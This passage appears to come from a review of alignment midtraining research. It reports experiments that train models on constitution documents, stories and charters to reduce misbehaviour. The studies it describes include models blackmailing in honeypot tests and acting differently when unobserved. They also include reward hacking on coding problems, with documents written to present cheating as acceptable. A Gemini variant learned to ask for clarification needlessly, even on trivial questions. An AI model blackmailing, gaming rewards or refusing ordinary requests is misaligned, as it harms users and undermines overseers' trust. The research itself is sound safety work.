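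Advice that looked nothing like the test therefore worked as well as 28 times as much test-like data. But the advice data also differed in quality, because Claude had rewritten every reply with the relevant part of the constitution at hand. Without this final step, the misalignment rate was 19%, worse than with the judge-filtered scenarios. So the unfamiliar setting alone does not explain the result, and training on careful replies to test-like scenarios might have taken far fewer than 85 million tokens to achieve it.

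The model trained on the advice also showed less misaligned behaviour on a broader automated assessment than either model trained on test-like scenarios. A model trained on scenarios like the test can score better on it than its general conduct warrants. For the confidentiality goal, a developer could train on conversations in which a user asks whether to tell a friend's secret, and reserve for testing those in which someone tries to extract a secret.

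### Documents and stories about Claude's constitution

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs. Training on both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The documents included blog posts, podcast transcripts and academic papers. Claude listed about a hundred types of document, divided them into several thousand subtypes and drafted documents for each. Another copy of Claude then checked every draft against the constitution and rewrote it.

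The final filter scored each document on its consistency with the constitution, not on whether it discussed the constitution. The writing instructions allowed for stories that never mentioned the constitution and called for some neutral or critical documents. Filtering by topic would have removed those stories, and filtering for approval would have removed the criticism. Anthropic did not publish the cut-off or the share of documents removed, and did not compare filtered with unfiltered documents, so the filter's contribution is unknown. However, the 19% result for unrewritten advice suggests that rewriting can matter a great deal.

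The model recalled the constitution less well when the researchers turned each document into a question about Claude and an answer with the same content. They suspect that models mainly learn facts from pretraining documents and learn how to use those facts from conversations. Adding more documents kept helping up to 350 million tokens, the largest amount they tried.

Adding about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens, reduced blackmail and other bad behaviour on the honeypots by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Most of the stories had nothing to do with blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. Anthropic wrote them to show an AI setting healthy boundaries and limiting its self-criticism, but the researchers acknowledge that any stories about a kind, ethical AI might have worked.

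### Ranking a constitution's values

A constitution covers so much that a developer might want to put its most important parts first. Desiree Cho and colleagues tested one way of doing this in 2026. They extracted 40 values from Anthropic's constitution and embedded the definition of each one. A value's centrality is its average cosine similarity to the others:

$$c_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \cos(v_i, v_j).$$

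Suppose a rulebook has three values: "keep secrets", "respect privacy" and "be helpful". Secrets and privacy have a similarity of 0.7, privacy and helpfulness 0.5, and secrets and helpfulness 0.3. Each value's centrality is its average similarity to the other two, which is 0.6 for privacy, 0.5 for secrets and 0.4 for helpfulness, so privacy comes first. These similarities compare the meanings of the definitions, whereas the graph that Kyrychenko and colleagues built for C3AI compared the choices a model made under each principle.

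Cho and colleagues grouped the 40 values into four clusters. Core ethical values were the most central, with an average of 0.632, followed by identity and wellbeing (0.598), safe conduct (0.588) and honesty (0.578). They generated 394 million tokens of documents and used them to midtrain versions of a 120-billion-parameter model. They trained some versions on the clusters in order from most to least central, and others on a uniform mix. Only some of the documents included explicit reasoning about the values.

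Neither the order of the documents nor the reasoning had much lasting effect, but having the documents at all made a clear difference. The models blackmailed about 18 percentage points less often than a model given only ordinary text, and this held after midtraining, after fine-tuning on conversations and after further training on maths. They also did better on safety questions unlike those in the documents. But after fine-tuning on conversations, they were no longer better at resisting pressure over two turns, resolving conflicts between values or behaving the same when unobserved.

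The ordering test was not very demanding, because the four centralities were close together. It also does not test centrality as a way to select values, since every model trained on constitutional documents was trained on documents about all four clusters. Honesty was the least central of the four, which is a good reason not to discard values for low centrality. A short rule about secrets might also score low only because few other rules resemble it.

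### When fine-tuning contradicts the documents

Baines and colleagues designed their shipping charter to test whether documents still have an effect when the fine-tuning is less favourable. The model has to choose a crew by one of two rules, either following the charter or picking whoever costs least. They midtrained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of charter documents, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest.

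When the two rules later led to different choices of crew, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. A model trained on documents about minimising costs chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. Up to this point, the documents had the effect that Li and colleagues would predict.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with ones in which a cheaper crew won contrary to the charter. The charter-trained model then followed the charter only 13% of the time. In the opposite experiment, making 2% of the examples favour the charter reduced the other model's preference for the cheapest crew from 92% to 46%.

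The conflicting examples were stronger evidence than their 2% share suggests, because the other 98% fitted both rules equally well. Every example that could distinguish the rules supported the same one, so these examples should influence a model that learns from evidence. Still, a developer rarely knows which few conversations in a large fine-tuning set contradict the rulebook, and asking the model about its values might not reveal the change. After training on the conflicting examples, the model could still explain the charter and said about as often as before that it preferred rules to profit.

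Conflicting data did less damage in Li and colleagues' set-up. When Baines and colleagues reversed the lesson in 2% of the conversations, Qwen2.5's misalignment rate was 31% with the documents and 65% without them. The documents helped, but the rate had been 6% with no reversed conversations, and it returned to the original model's rate when 20% were reversed. For the confidentiality goal, finding the few conversations in which an assistant passes on private information may help more than writing another million documents.

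The effect of the charter documents also depended on the training that followed. With a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model, the documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points over a control when followed by supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 points when followed by reinforcement learning on the same kind of decisions without written-out reasoning. In a version that reasoned first, the model sometimes quoted the charter and then picked the cheaper crew anyway.

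### Rules that fine-tuning leaves out

Developers cannot demonstrate every rule in every situation, so they hope models will learn the rest from documents. Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on clear examples of five of a charter's seven clauses. GLM-4.5-Air followed the two missing clauses 53% of the time after training on charter documents and 19% after training only on unrelated text. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. Both models followed the five demonstrated clauses almost perfectly, with or without the documents.

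Some of the gain came from examples in the documents. Half the charter documents contained worked examples, including some about the two missing clauses. When the researchers replaced those with plain descriptions of the same length, the gain shrank in both models. A corpus about discretion should therefore probably include stories in which someone keeps a secret, and a legal article like item A would be a weak substitute.

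A second test used "Python 4", an invented programming language in which, for instance, every line ends with two semicolons. At every model size, fine-tuning on four of the language's rules reduced models' use of four others that had appeared only in documents. With reinforcement learning on a reasoning model, use of the undemonstrated rules rose but levelled off around 20%, while use of the demonstrated rules climbed above 70%. Most of these results come from single training runs in artificial worlds, so the exact rates are a poor guide to what would happen with a real constitution.

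### A value that faded

Concern for animals is a useful test case because ordinary safety training hardly covers it. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained copies of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on either about 2,500 documents or a similar number of questions and answers, all favourable to animal welfare. On their own test of compassionate reasoning, the model trained on documents scored 76.8%, and the one trained on questions and answers scored 40.4%.

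A 27-fold difference in the amount of relevant training text complicates this comparison. The model trained on 5.12 million relevant tokens from the documents and 0.19 million from the conversations, because the documents were much longer and the model learned from every word of them but only from the assistant's side of the conversations.

The researchers then fine-tuned both models on conversations unrelated to animals. After 2,500 examples, the scores were 47.9% and 41.7%. After 5,000, they were 52.2% and 51.7%, so the advantage from the documents had disappeared. None of the conversations argued against animal welfare, so training on unrelated topics was apparently enough to remove the advantage. However, Brazilek and Tidmarsh used few documents and a small model.

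Documents that linked compassion to the character of AI assistants worked better than documents that only praised animal welfare. The model that wrote the documents also affected the result. With identical instructions, documents by a small Gemini model led to a score of 46.7%, compared with 38.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.3% for a Grok model. Each score came from one training run.

The template for the AI-linked documents cites supposed Berkeley research showing that AI systems trained to be helpful naturally develop empathy for non-human beings. Appeals to trusted institutions were especially effective, but a developer who copies this technique risks teaching a model false facts along with the value. In the instructions for its constitutional documents, Anthropic told Claude to avoid this kind of invention.

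### Teaching traits to Gemini 3 Flash

In June 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar attempt with Gemini 3 Flash. They used a short list of desirable traits to generate documents for midtraining and conversations for fine-tuning. They tested the models on unfamiliar situations, including five-turn conversations in which another model adapted its pressure to try to get Gemini to violate a trait.

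The conversations improved results on all four alignment tests. The documents improved results on most of them and often added to the effect of the conversations. Midtraining also made models better at stating the traits, though early versions could list the right values and still failed to act on them.

Getting midtraining to work took many weeks, and early attempts badly damaged the model's other abilities. The team thinks it helped to start from a pretrained model instead of one already trained to converse. They also began planning each document around the trait, the action that would show it, and how the text would make the reason clear. As at Anthropic, the final critique and rewrite seemed to be the most important step, and the team advises developers on a budget to save their best model for it.

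A filter that checks one example at a time can miss a problem with the whole set. The team training Gemini wrote examples of it asking for clarification when a request was unclear. Each example was reasonable, but together they taught the model to ask for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?". A set of conversations in which an assistant always protects a secret could teach a model to treat every question about another person as suspicious.

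The team therefore had a model read batches of examples and list recurring patterns, then counted each pattern across a larger sample. One pattern was opening a reply by validating the user's feelings, which the researchers suspected made Gemini more willing to endorse delusions. Removing examples with this pattern reduced the share of the model's replies that opened this way from 26% to 20%, but did not change how often it endorsed delusions.

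### Why the results differ

The studies mostly agree that documents work best when later conversations reinforce the same lesson, but they disagree about what happens otherwise. Anthropic found that the advantage from its documents survived reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour. OpenAI found that the effect of documents about misbehaving AIs tended to disappear after reasoning training, which was not aimed at harmlessness. In the Arcadia experiments, a few contrary examples were enough to remove the documents' effect.

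Another explanation concerns what the model believes before it reads the documents. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) wrote roughly 56,000 documents that present reward hacking (cheating a test to earn a reward) as an acceptable way to help developers find flaws. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on these documents, then rewarded it for cheating on coding problems. Models that learn to cheat this way often start misbehaving in general, and the researchers hoped the documents would prevent that.

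The model came to defend reward hacking, even in debates. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models not trained on the documents. Putting much the same message in a prompt during reinforcement learning did prevent the wider misbehaviour. When documents linked reward hacking to particular ethical opinions, the models that learned to cheat adopted those opinions, as intended.

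Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add a new association but have trouble overriding an old one. This fits the cheese experiment, since few models start out with a reason to prefer cream cheese to Brie. It fits Anthropic's results less well, because Kutasov and colleagues think their stories worked by replacing expectations about AI that Claude had learned from science fiction. Those expectations may have been easier to replace because pretraining text also contains plenty of well-behaved AIs.

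The choice of starting model may explain some of the remaining differences in results. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained a model that could already hold a conversation on their documents, and the effect faded. Li and colleagues used base models for the cheese experiment, and Google DeepMind got better results after switching to a pretrained model. But none of these studies varied only the starting model.

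Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of timing in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. A classifier rated the harmfulness of about 500 million web documents from 0 to 5. The researchers kept the documents rated 3 or higher instead of deleting them, added an equal amount of harmless text, and had a model insert a short first-person comment based on a constitution into each document. A three-billion-parameter model that read these comments throughout pretraining followed the constitution better than one that read the same comments only in midtraining. It also made safer choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas, where the midtrained model did no better than one without comments.

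The gap on the dilemmas was about 4 percentage points for a smaller model trained on 100 billion tokens and 19 points for the larger one trained on 500 billion. However, comments in midtraining worked better for resisting jailbreaks than comments spread through pretraining. All the benefits shrank when the fine-tuning replies did not match the character the comments established.
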